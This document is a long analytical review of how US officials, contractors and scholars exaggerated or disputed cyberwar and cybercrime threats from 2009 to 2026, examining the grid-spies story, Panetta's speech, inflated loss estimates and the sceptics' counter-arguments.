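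The Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ With a Big Story on Grid Spies* (2009) called the Wall Street Journal's story a major scoop. Security specialists were less impressed. Marcus Sachs, the former White House official who had described Washington's surprise in 2001, told Dark Reading's *WSJ's Meatless 'Spies' Story* (2009) that his first thought was "Where is the beef?" Sachs believed intrusions were happening but considered them old news. He and his colleagues wanted to know what the software was. Its location also mattered, because access to a power company's e-mail does not necessarily let a spy open its circuit breakers.

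Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Scientific American that the story was "all hype" and felt as though somebody had planted it, perhaps an agency seeking money. He had no evidence for this, so readers couldn't check his suspicion, just as they couldn't check the officials' claim. He agreed, though, that the grid could be a target.

Twenty-two days after the article appeared, Representative Bennie Thompson introduced *H. R. 2195* (2009), a bill to give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) more power over grid security. Its opening section, which sets out Congress's reasons for acting, included the officials' claim in nearly the same words as the newspaper. Most of those who repeated the claim over the next year left out the caveats. The last example in the table comes from a legal blog, Cyber Law Tracker (2010).

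| Date | Who made the claim | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2009 | Unnamed officials, in the *Wall Street Journal* | Spies left software that "could be used to disrupt the system", but there was no immediate danger |
| 30 April 2009 | Sponsors of H.R. 2195 | News reports said that intruders had "routinely penetrated and compromised" the grid's control systems |
| 21 July 2009 | Representative Yvette Clarke, at a hearing | Intruders were "positioned to activate malicious code" and destroy parts of the grid |
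| 10 June 2010 | Senator Susan Collins, in the Senate | Press reports said that hackers had "allegedly" left hidden software |
| June 2010 | Cyber Law Tracker | "U.S. intelligence officials reported" that spies had penetrated the grid and its control systems |

Collins was the most careful, since she made clear that she was relying on the press. Clarke went furthest. The transcript of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Securing the Modern Electric Grid from Physical and Cyber Attacks* (2009) shows her sentence about malicious code as a quotation from the *Journal*, but it is not in the article.

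The story also lent support to *Cyber War*, which claimed that foreign hackers had planted "logic bombs", programs that can do damage later, throughout the grid. The *New York Times* reviewer noted that the *Journal* had reported the same thing. The book and the newspaper both relied on unnamed officials, so readers couldn't tell whether the claims came from separate sources. Dick Cheney's use of the aluminium tubes story in 2002 was similar, except that government experts had contradicted the claim about the tubes. Nobody has shown that the grid story was false, and investigators later documented intrusions into American infrastructure.

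It is harder to say whether the article led to the bill. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *House and Senate Homeland Security Chairmen Introduce Bill to Dramatically Increase FERC's Cyber Security Authority* (2009), called the proposal a direct response to recent events, including the news reports. But FERC's chairman had asked Congress for more authority in May 2008, almost a year before the article. Clarke said she and a colleague had been reviewing grid security for nearly three years. In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory had filmed the Aurora test, which showed how hackers could shake a generator apart. The article probably added urgency to a bill its sponsors already had reason to want.

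The bill contained better evidence than the leak. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, had asked utilities to identify computer equipment critical to the grid's operation. Only 23% of those that responded had listed any, and the corporation suspected that many had overlooked equipment they were supposed to protect. The survey came from a named organisation and concerned a specific weakness, so Congress had a reason to look at the rules whether or not the spies existed.

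### Panetta's speech

Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave the best-known warning of the period on 11 October 2012, aboard an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in New York. He had spoken of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" many times before, according to the U.S. Army's *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (2012), but this time he gave more details.

Panetta's best evidence in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012) was of harm that had already happened. Two months before the speech, he said, a virus called Shamoon had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, which had to replace them. He then said that intruders had gained access to the control systems of American infrastructure, but he did not say where or when. Finally, he described what attackers could do with that access, such as derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals or contaminating a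 city's water.

Panetta said "could" when he described these disasters. But a listener might easily have taken the Saudi attack as evidence for them, though Panetta had said only that Shamoon destroyed data. He gave no example of an attack that had derailed a train or poisoned a water supply. He also said it was "a pre-9/11 moment" and that "the attackers are plotting", without saying who they were.

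The organisers of Panetta's speech had promised newly declassified information. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* criticised the speech for repeating what security websites had published two months earlier. The earlier publication made the speech less newsworthy but more credible, because people could check what Panetta said about Shamoon, though not what he said about American control systems.

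Panetta wanted Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which had stalled in the Senate. He asked for legal protection for companies that shared threat information with the government, and for basic security standards at power plants, waterworks and pipelines.

### Who gained from the spending

Some of the people who gave warnings stood to gain from them. By 2010, Mike McConnell, a former director of the NSA and of national intelligence, was a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the government's ten largest information technology contractors. He told a Senate hearing that year that the United States would lose a cyberwar. According to Security Debrief, he also urged senators to pass a bill sponsored by Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe. The two senators wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article in support of their bill and opened it with his warning.

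The cybersecurity market was growing quickly. Analysts expected the federal government to spend $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015, and the Defense Department asked for more than $3.2 billion for 2012. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms makers set up cybersecurity divisions as they prepared for cuts elsewhere. Brito and Watkins call this an emerging "cyber-industrial complex", after President Dwight Eisenhower's warning about the arms industry. They show that the companies had a motive to exaggerate the threat, but they cite no document like Rumsfeld's memo showing that a contractor did so knowingly.

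Much of the money also came before the warnings they criticise. Gorman reported that Congress had approved $17 billion in secret funds to protect government networks under the Bush administration, which left office in January 2009. The CSIS report had come out only a month earlier, and *Cyber War* came out more than a year later. Earlier warnings and actual break-ins at government departments may have helped win that money.

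The clearest example of local interests is the competition to host the headquarters of a cyber command that the Air Force was planning in early 2008. Communities in 18 states wanted it because it promised at least 10,000 jobs. Bossier City in Louisiana proposed a $100 million office complex and began with an $11 million bomb-resistant "cyber fortress" with a moat. A development foundation in Omaha bought 136 acres and offered the land to the Air Force. Louisiana's governor raised the subject with President Bush at a meeting about recovery from Hurricane Katrina.

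None of these places got the command. Defense Secretary Robert Gates created Cyber Command as a joint command for all the armed services and put it at Fort Meade in Maryland, beside the NSA. Brito and Watkins write that the Air Force established it in 2010, but an article they cite correctly credits Gates. Maryland's politicians had campaigned for the command too, and Senator Barbara Mikulski had declared that "we are at war". But the NSA's director would also lead the command, which was an obvious practical reason to put it there. The contest shows that politicians wanted the jobs, but not that they invented the need for a command or that their lobbying decided where it went.

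### What happened to the bills

The CSIS commission's report influenced *S. 773* (2009), the Cybersecurity Act of 2009, which Rockefeller and Snowe introduced on 1 April that year. The bill's first finding ranks weak protection of computer networks among "the most urgent national security problems", in a sentence taken almost unchanged from the report, and the next finding copies more of it. The grid story appeared a week later, so it can't have prompted the bill. The senators may also have had older reasons. eWeek, a technology publication, traced the bill to years of complaints after September 2001 that neither companies nor officials were doing enough.

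The Cybersecurity Act of 2009 would have required cybersecurity professionals to hold a federal licence and funded regional centres, scholarships and research. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Analysis of S. 773, Cybersecurity Act of 2009* (2009) argued that the bill's "heavy-handed" rules treated telecommunications like any other infrastructure and put civil liberties at risk. In *The Cybersecurity Act of 2009* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin considered many of its provisions poorly thought out, even though he found its summary of the threat, if anything, too mild. The bill died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *US SB773* (2009).

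The House bill on the grid died in committee. *House Hearing Highlights Fight Over FERC Cybersecurity Powers* reported that power companies were resisting wider federal authority because they wanted to keep their part in writing the standards. In June 2010 the House passed a similar measure, the GRID Act, but it never became law. The day after the House vote, Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a broader bill. It covered civilian federal networks and the most vital private infrastructure, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Public, Private Sector Cyber Experts Assess Cybersecurity Bill* (2010). That bill also failed, although Collins had cited the grid story in support of it.

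Lieberman, Collins, Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein together sponsored the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. That August it won 52 votes in the Senate, eight short of the 60 it needed to proceed. *Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warns of 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012) attributes the defeat to privacy concerns, but business groups had also lobbied against the bill's security standards, even after its sponsors made them voluntary. The bill failed again in November, despite Panetta's speech in October. In February 2013 President Barack Obama issued an executive order that led to voluntary standards.

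Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats with the government or each other. Panetta had asked for this in 2012, but the act did not include the security standards he wanted for power plants and pipelines. By then Congress also had real incidents to consider. Earlier that year, the government had disclosed that intruders had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office.

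The alarm influenced what Congress discussed and how it wrote its bills, but there is little sign that it persuaded Congress to regulate. Brito and Watkins had feared both needless regulation and needless spending, and their economic argument suggests why spending was easier. When the government buys security, a few contractors gain a lot and millions of taxpayers each lose a little, so hardly anyone objects. Security standards are harder to impose because the power and telecommunications companies that have to pay for them are well organised and can resist.

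A later CSIS task force took a more favourable view of the results, writing in *From Awareness to Action* that much had been done since 2008 but that the country was still at risk. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from the warnings and how much from the break-ins.

### Evidence first, then costs and benefits

Brito and Watkins did not rule out regulation, but they wanted officials to declassify evidence of the threat first, and to treat espionage, denial-of-service attacks and attacks on infrastructure as separate problems. They thought the government should then follow its usual procedure for new rules by asking whether private companies had good reason to protect themselves, considering alternatives to regulation, and comparing each option's costs and benefits.

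Their own first attempt at this analysis is incomplete. They argue that a company has every reason to guard its trade secrets, because it loses money if someone steals them. They see a better case for regulation when a home user's hijacked computer attacks other people, because the user has less reason to act. But they set aside attacks on the power grid, where a company's interests may differ most from the public's, because they had seen no good evidence of such a threat.

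If a blackout would cost the country 100 units and the power company 10, a 1-unit safeguard that prevents it is worthwhile for the country when the risk is above 1%, but for the company only when the risk is above 10%. A rule requiring the safeguard would make sense between those figures. Below 1%, the safeguard would cost more than it saved the country. The case for the rule therefore depends on the probability of a blackout, and nobody had given the public good grounds for estimating it.

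Epstein thought Brito and Watkins asked for too much. Nobody demands a public count of foreign spies before paying for the CIA, he argued, so the government should rely on cybersecurity experts in the same way. He agreed that large contractors often cared more about revenue than about solving problems. But researchers had been discussing these problems long before the contractors arrived, and a danger can be real even if companies profit from it or information about it is secret.

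Epstein is right about profit and secrecy, but his comparison with the CIA is less convincing. The public had relied on intelligence experts before the Iraq war, which is why Brito and Watkins wanted evidence that could be checked. They also did not ask for a complete count of attacks. Epstein himself wrote that he had seen senior managers in the software industry dismiss threats because nobody could show them hard data. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, also complained that the government kept too much of this information secret.

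### What the critics had at stake

Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University whose scholars are generally sceptical of regulation. Their colleague Adam Thierer wrote for Technology Liberation Front, a blog "dedicated to keeping politicians' hands off the 'net". He warned that exaggerated threats would lead people to stop listening, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, but he said he mainly feared that panic would bring precautionary rules for the internet. Someone who fears such rules has a reason to doubt evidence of danger, just as a contractor has a reason to believe it.

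Readers can check Brito and Watkins's work on the blackouts against the investigators' public findings. Their broader judgement about the size of the threat is harder to check, and they seem to have softened it. In their working paper of April 2011, they wrote that cyber-doom rhetoric lacked clear public evidence of "a serious threat". In the journal version later that year, they wrote that it lacked evidence of "doomsday threats", and added that the risks from criminals and hostile states were "no doubt real and pressing".

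## How cybercrime losses were exaggerated

Brito and Watkins wanted the government to compare costs and benefits before regulating, which requires some idea of what cybercrime costs. For several years American officials put the worldwide cost at $1 trillion a year, a figure that came from McAfee, which sells antivirus software.

### A trillion dollars in a press release

In 2008 McAfee commissioned a survey of about 1,000 technology executives around the world. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report, which McAfee released in Davos on 29 January 2009, during the World Economic Forum. The companies had lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property in a year. The report included no estimate of the worldwide total, but McAfee announced in the headline of its press release that businesses had lost more than $1 trillion.

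Sal Viveros, the McAfee public relations official who oversaw the project, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that people had kept asking for a total, so a group of technology, marketing and sales staff calculated one (Maass and Rajagopalan, 2012). They multiplied the average loss of $4.6 million by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. To reach $1 trillion, they must have assumed about 217,000 such companies. Each dollar of loss that an executive reported therefore added roughly $217 to the total, so overestimating a loss by $100 million would have added nearly $22 billion.

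Such mistakes are easy to make because a thief who copies a design leaves the original in place, and the owner may never learn whether a competitor used the copy.

The Purdue researchers did not accept the figure. Jackie Rees Ulmer saw it in a draft of the press release a few days before the launch and says she told McAfee she was concerned. Viveros said Purdue never told McAfee the data could not support the figure. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering whom the report listed as a contributor, learned of the figure only when McAfee announced it. He called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

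In May 2009 President Obama used the figure in his first major speech on cybersecurity, though he said "up to $1 trillion" and the press release had said "more than". The White House review he was presenting cited the press release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, told Maass and Rajagopalan that she had trusted the number because Purdue researchers seemed to be behind it. She grew wary once she asked about the method. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, still cited the figure in July 2012 when he urged Congress to pass cybersecurity legislation, and Senators Lieberman and Collins had also mentioned it.

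Alexander gave a second figure, $250 billion a year for intellectual property stolen from American companies, and credited it to Symantec, a rival of McAfee. Symantec had taken the figure from another source, and its footnote cited a legal paper that did not contain it. Maass and Rajagopalan traced the number to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not developed the number and referred them to a Justice Department document, which cited the US Trade Representative. The Trade Representative's office referred them to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

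McAfee then paid CSIS, the think tank behind the 2008 commission, for a new study. In 2013 CSIS estimated that cybercrime cost the United States between $20 billion and $140 billion a year, according to The Verge Today's *New study says cybercrime may cost 140 billion annually*. McAfee had valued stolen information at what a company spent to acquire it, while CSIS tried to measure what the company lost because somebody else now had it. If a thief copies a drug formula that took $100 million to develop but never manages to make the drug, the loss is $100 million under McAfee's method and almost nothing under CSIS's.

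CSIS warned that its numbers were not definitive and gave a wide range for that reason. Even so, an early draft of McAfee's press release put the American loss at $100 billion, in the upper part of the range, according to International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated*.

Later estimates rose again. *Cybercrime as a Tax on the Internet Economy* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a 2014 McAfee report that cybercrime took 15% to 20% of the $2 trillion to $3 trillion the internet economy generates each year, which works out at $300 billion to $600 billion. In December 2020 McAfee and CSIS published an estimate of just over $1 trillion, but a later global figure doesn't make the 2009 calculation any sounder.

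### How one answer becomes $10 billion

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, explains why surveys of cybercrime losses go wrong so easily. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses in a country of 200 million adults. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the national estimate. If 20 people report losing $500 each, the estimate is $2 billion. If one more person reports losing $50,000, it rises by $10 billion to $12 billion.

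The person may really have lost $50,000, but if somebody typed an extra zero and the loss was $5,000, the survey has overstated the total by $9 billion. Mistakes in the other direction can't make up for this, because nobody can report losing less than nothing. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the total by only $100 million. It would take 90 such victims to cancel the error, and the survey found only 20 victims.

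Careful sampling does not solve the problem, because a few people can account for much of the total loss. The richest 1% of American households own about a third of the country's wealth, so a survey of 1,000 households estimates that third from about ten answers. Cybercrime surveys get even fewer useful answers, since most people have lost nothing. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, and losses among those 20 are as concentrated as American wealth, about half the estimate comes from one person.

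In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, estimated that identity theft cost $15.6 billion. Its researchers had excluded two survey answers, one of them because the respondent was describing something other than identity theft. Those answers would have added $37.3 billion, bringing the total to about $53 billion, close to the FTC's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. Without them, losses appeared to collapse in 2006 and then recover.

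People who have suffered a crime may also be more willing to answer questions about it. If victims of a rare crime are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey will overstate their share about fivefold. In his speech, Alexander cited a Symantec estimate of $388 billion a year, including the value of lost time, which came from a survey open to these errors. It covered almost 20,000 people in 24 countries, or only about 800 per country.

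Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody could place any faith in surveys of cybercrime losses. Their argument is strongest against false answers, which push totals up. Sampling can also push totals down, because a survey that misses the few people with enormous losses will come out too low. The company that paid for the survey may be less likely to publicise a low result.

### Separating losses from the cost of defence

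In February 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the arms company BAE, estimated in a report for the Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. It said companies lost £21 billion of this, mainly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Many experts and journalists did not believe the estimate. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of researchers that included Ross Anderson to set out what was known about the cost of cybercrime.

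*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) divided the cost to society into three parts: direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. In phishing, where criminals trick people into revealing their passwords, direct losses include the money taken from victims' accounts and the time victims spend getting new passwords. Indirect losses fall on society regardless of who the victims are, for example when nervous customers avoid online banking and banks have to keep more branches open. Defence costs include spam filters, antivirus software and police work.

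The three parts can differ greatly. The owners of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion keeping spam out. Someone who heard only one of these figures might conclude that the criminals were very rich or that spam hardly mattered.

The researchers also separated old crimes that had moved online from new ones. Tax and welfare fraud, which people now commit on electronic forms, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, and payment card fraud cost tens of dollars. Common new scams, such as fake antivirus software, each took only tens of cents per citizen. Criminals' total earnings from new crimes might have been a couple of dollars per citizen, while the indirect and defence costs of those crimes were at least ten times as high.

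Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their estimates because they expected people to quote the total without the caveats. Their results table also has no figure for stolen business secrets, which made up most of Detica's estimate and all of McAfee's headline figure of a trillion dollars. They therefore did not prove that McAfee's figure was too high, and nobody had good enough data to tell whether it was.

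Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the work in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and got "pretty much the same result", according to Clayton (2020), one of the researchers. About half of all property crime was now online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more electronically. A headline about doubled losses would have been true even though a typical payment had become slightly safer.

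Both studies recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. Criminals' low earnings alone don't justify this, since they might have earned far more if nobody had filtered spam. The better argument is that a few gangs commit many of the crimes, so arresting them could save millions of people the cost of defending themselves. Those arrests depend on other countries cooperating, and the 2012 study criticized Russia for not doing enough.

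### Why the FBI's total is too low

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for 2025. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. Investment fraud accounted for more than $8.6 billion. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* puts the losses from these at $893 million, about 4% of the total.

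Security companies circulate much larger figures. eSentire, for example, put the worldwide cost of cybercrime in 2024 at $9.5 trillion, more than 570 times the FBI's total for that year and roughly 9% of the world's economic output. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and listed eSentire's among those with no published method.

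Another widely repeated figure, $6 trillion, came from the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures. The blog post *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* traces it to a starting figure of $3 trillion, whose only source was a Microsoft blog post from January 2016. Morgan (2020), the editor-in-chief of Cybersecurity Ventures, defended McAfee's original $1 trillion figure as "on the money" in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*.

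Some very large estimates have a published method but measure something other than actual losses. In 2018 RAND produced three models with totals from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that two of them left out the probability of an attack and estimated only what attackers could destroy. One of these counted every kind of asset, including cornfields. The third assumed that whole industries lost the same share of revenue as companies in a database of unusually costly attacks. RAND was not trying to measure actual annual losses, and anyone who quotes its totals as annual losses presents damage attackers could do as damage they did.

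The FBI's total, by contrast, understates losses. Most complaints come from the United States, and most victims never complain. The head of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) said that the complaints it received in 2016 represented 10% to 12% of American victims. The total also leaves out most of the cost of repairs and prevention. Victims of ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, made more than 3,600 complaints in 2025 but reported losses of only $32.3 million, about $9,000 each. The FBI says many of them left out lost business and the cost of repairing their systems, according to Security Point Break (2026).

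Correcting for all this takes a lot of guesswork. If victims reported 10% of their losses in 2024, true American losses were $166 billion. The world economy is about 3.8 times the size of the American one, which suggests roughly $630 billion worldwide. If victims reported 90%, the same calculation gives $70 billion worldwide. The 10% assumption is probably too pessimistic, because people who lose a fortune have more reason to report it than people who lose $50. The FBI also recovers some of the money.

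Lukosiute and colleagues prefer to start from surveys of random samples of people and businesses. They estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including $100 billion for defence, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They leave out losses from stolen business secrets because these are hard to measure.

| Figure | What it covers | Basis |
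|---|---|---|
| $20.9 billion (2025) | Losses reported to the FBI, mostly by Americans | Victims' complaints |
| About $500 billion a year | Worldwide losses, repairs and defence, without stolen secrets | Surveys and spending figures, scaled up |
| $9.5 trillion (2024) | Worldwide "cost of cybercrime" | No published method |

Lukosiute and colleagues wanted a baseline for judging how much harm AI adds. Some AI companies have treated $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, and a 20% rise in cybercrime would cause that much. But estimates of total losses range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so nobody could detect such a rise in the total.

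### What a loss estimate should disclose

Florêncio and Herley would give no weight to a survey that does not disclose its method. They would also discard one that reports only the average loss, without the median (the middle answer) or another measure of how concentrated the losses are. In one set of IC3 complaints the average was $5,580 and the median $575, because a few large losses made up most of the total. Readers also need to know how many victims answered and whether anyone checked the largest claims. These rules would have caught some bad numbers, but cybercrime statistics need checking even when they come from respected institutions. A 2025 paper on AI-driven ransomware from such a source has since been withdrawn.

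Anyone who publishes a national or worldwide total for cybercrime losses should state which costs it includes, whether the losses are actual or potential, and what multiplier the researchers used to scale up from their sample. The publisher should also give a range and name whoever paid for the work.

The $500 billion estimate meets most of these requirements, and readers who follow the calculation will find weak points. The business half of the estimate is based on a British government survey of 2,180 companies, only about 150 of which had suffered a harmful attack. The survey asked about each company's worst incident, so Lukosiute and colleagues tripled the cost to account for other incidents, and they admit that this multiplier was a judgement. They then multiplied by 1.8 to include the public sector and by about 32 to cover the world, although the British government had warned that extrapolating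 its cost figures would produce very wide margins of error.

The estimate of losses to individuals uses an American survey that covered only six types of crime. Lukosiute and colleagues list those crimes as 14% of all cybercrime against individuals in 2024, but their calculation uses an older figure of 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimate from $200 billion to about $440 billion. Readers can find this discrepancy because the study sets out each step of its calculation. eSentire has not done so for its $9.5 trillion estimate.

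## The backlash, and how events tested both sides, 2012 to 2026

In February 2012, eight months before Leon Panetta's speech aboard the aircraft carrier, Thomas Rid of King's College London published the article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". Brito and Watkins had mainly complained that the public lacked evidence of a catastrophic threat, but Rid and the other sceptical scholars who soon joined the argument gave reasons to think catastrophe was unlikely, so later attacks could prove them wrong.

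### Can a cyberattack be an act of war?

Rid argued that an act of war must have a political aim, be a means of making an enemy comply, and be capable of killing someone. He knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions and did not expect one.

Stone (2012) objected in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* that an attack meant to break things rather than kill people can still be an act of war. His example was two American air raids in 1943 on Schweinfurt, the town where Germany made almost all its ball bearings. The first raid killed 203 people on the ground and the second killed 276, but the targets were the factories. Rid had also written that people always learn eventually who committed an act of war. Stone replied that a government might use force in secret and never admit it.

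The Schweinfurt example doesn't quite work, because Rid required only that an act be able to kill, and bombing a town can kill people. Stone also claimed less than his title suggests. He admitted in his opening lines that cyberwar might not take place, and argued only that it could.

In *More Attacks, Less Violence*, Rid (2013) answered that computer code "does not come with its own explosive charge". An attacker who wants to hurt people with code has to use the energy of the machine it controls, and damaging machinery through software takes specialised work for each target. Rid thought hacking was making sabotage and spying less violent, because a saboteur who can stop a factory from a keyboard doesn't need to blow it up.

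This is a good reason to expect few deaths, but cyberattacks can still kill people indirectly. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

Calling an attack "war" can invite a military response. During the 2007 attacks, Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause. But whether an attack counts as war is a poor guide to how worried people should be. An attack that cost billions and killed nobody, as one did in 2017, would fall outside Rid's definition.

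### What an attacker would gain

In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) argued that people who warned of cyberwar had confused what attackers could do with what they would want to do. Suppose a government threatens to black out a rival's capital unless the rival gives up some territory. To make the threat believable, the government has to reveal something about the weakness it plans to use, which the rival can then repair. If the government attacks without warning, engineers will restore the power, so the government gains little unless its troops or aircraft exploit the confusion. If it stays anonymous, the rival doesn't know whom to give in to. Gartzke concluded that cyberattacks would mostly help states that already had strong armed forces, the reverse of what American strategists had feared in the 1990s.

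Jon Lindsay, a collaborator of Gartzke's, argued with Kello over the same question in *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters published in 2014. Lindsay suggested that anyone worried about a digital Pearl Harbor should remember what happened to Japan after the real one. He also asked where the major cyberattacks were, if attacking was as easy as people said.

Lucas Kello of Oxford replied, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" He suggested that fear of retaliation might be restraining governments that had very destructive cyberweapons. He saw harm growing from Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 to Stuxnet and the Shamoon virus. Kello conceded that physical catastrophe might be the least probable danger. He worried more that a government would mistake spying for the start of an attack, or that private hackers would set off a crisis governments couldn't control.

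Kello is right that deterrence can hide a real capability. But everybody knew nuclear weapons worked, because the United States had destroyed two cities with them. Nobody had publicly shown that a cyberattack could shut down a country, so his reply has the same weakness as Clarke and Knake's suggestion that Russia was saving its best weapons. If fear of retaliation does deter governments, a catastrophic attack is less likely in peacetime, which helps Gartzke's case, but it could become much more likely in a war, when a government expects retaliation anyway.

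### Counting attacks between rival states

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted cyberattacks between states rather than relying on impressions. Their early results, which Shostack + Friends Blog (2012) quoted, covered 2001 to 2011 and the 124 pairs of states most prone to conflict. Only 20 pairs had engaged in cyberattacks, 95 times in all. The worst cases, Stuxnet and the spying program Flame, both scored three on a severity scale running from five, for minimal damage, to one, for an attack that killed someone.

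Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, extended the count to 192 incidents between 2000 and 2014. About half (97) were espionage, and another 70 were disruptions such as knocking websites offline. In the other 25, the attackers tried to degrade something the target depended on, as Stuxnet did. Only 5% of the incidents (about ten) changed what the target did. Valeriano and Maness also cite Kostyuk and Zhukov's study of 1,841 cyber events in Ukraine from 2013 to 2016, which found no discernible effect on the fighting. Both the 5% figure and the Ukraine finding support Gartzke's argument.

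This was much better than the figures officials had been using. In August 2017 the Defense Intelligence Agency tweeted a map from the security company Norse as though it showed real attacks in progress. According to Valeriano and Maness, the map showed traffic, probably from automated programs, hitting decoy computers. The map had the same fault as the Pentagon's count of probes.

But the dataset leaves out a lot. An incident counts only if it involves a pair of rival states, a government carried it out or approved it, and at least two verifiable sources support the attribution. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) objected that non-state groups are often more important online than states, and that a study of rival states will miss much of what these groups do. Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (2013) pointed out that publicly known incidents may not be representative,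 as Valeriano acknowledged.

Valeriano and Maness later compared hidden attacks to the underwater part of an iceberg, and argued that the iceberg eventually flips over and exposes a representative sample. They can't know that the sample is representative, since by their own account what remains hidden is unknowable. Still, nobody can hide a blackout, so the count is good evidence that governments had done little damage. It is much weaker evidence that they weren't preparing to do more, because spies can stay inside a power company's network undetected for years.

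A short quiet period also can't rule out a rare disaster. If a catastrophic attack had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of no attack would be 57% between 2001 and 2011, and about 26% over the 26 years from 2001 to 2026. At 20% a year, the chance of 26 quiet years falls to 0.3%. These figures are based on a constant annual risk, and the real risk surely varies. Still, they suggest that sceptics can cite the quiet as strong evidence that catastrophe wasn't imminent, but only as weak evidence against a serious long-term risk.

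In 2008 a CSIS commission warned that the United States was losing a hidden battle, but CSIS later moved towards the sceptics. Its *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* says that warning of imminent catastrophe was "possibly a reasonable strategy 22 years ago, but no longer".

### Would people panic?

Many cyber-doom scenarios lead from a blackout to riots and social breakdown. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, tested that last step against research on real disasters and wars. He had published an earlier version through the Mercatus Center, where Brito and Watkins worked. He drew on blackouts, the attacks of 11 September and Hurricane Katrina, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson Tempers Cyber Doom* (2011). He concluded that scenarios in which infrastructure failure causes social collapse were unrealistic. He also thought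 they encouraged governments to centralise and militarise network security, when governments should be helping communities recover.

Blackouts sometimes lead to disorder. New Yorkers mostly stayed calm when the power failed in August 2003, but in July 1977 a blackout of about a day set off looting and arson, and police arrested more than 3,000 people, though the city did not collapse. The city was poorer and its residents angrier in 1977, so the difference probably had more to do with social conditions than with the power failure itself.

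A better objection to Lawson is that most blackouts are short, and a determined enemy could attack the repairs. Hurricane Maria, which wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, gives some idea of what a long blackout is like. The last customers waited about eleven months for power. Puerto Rican society held together, but the government officially estimates that the storm and its aftermath killed 2,975 people. Evidence that people behave well in disasters is therefore reassuring about riots, but much less so about patients who need refrigerated medicine or dialysis.

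In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) also uses hurricanes to question the fear that a hostile state will black out a country and cause unrest. He points out that this has never happened, and calls the links in the chain of events fragile. An attacker would have to get into the grid, cause a wide blackout and keep the power off, and the public would then have to turn violent. If each of these four steps had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, about one attempt in 16 would end in violence. An attacker who completed only the first three steps could still do terrible harm.

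### From Stuxnet to the war with Iran

By 2026 there were enough serious attacks to compare with what both sides had expected. The table gives approximate figures for the main ones.

| Attack | Damage | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | Set back enrichment for months |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Cut power to 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
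| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Cut power to part of Kyiv | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers at companies worldwide, with losses in the billions of dollars | Days to weeks at most companies |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Stopped a pipeline carrying nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel | Five days |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Weeks for some customers |
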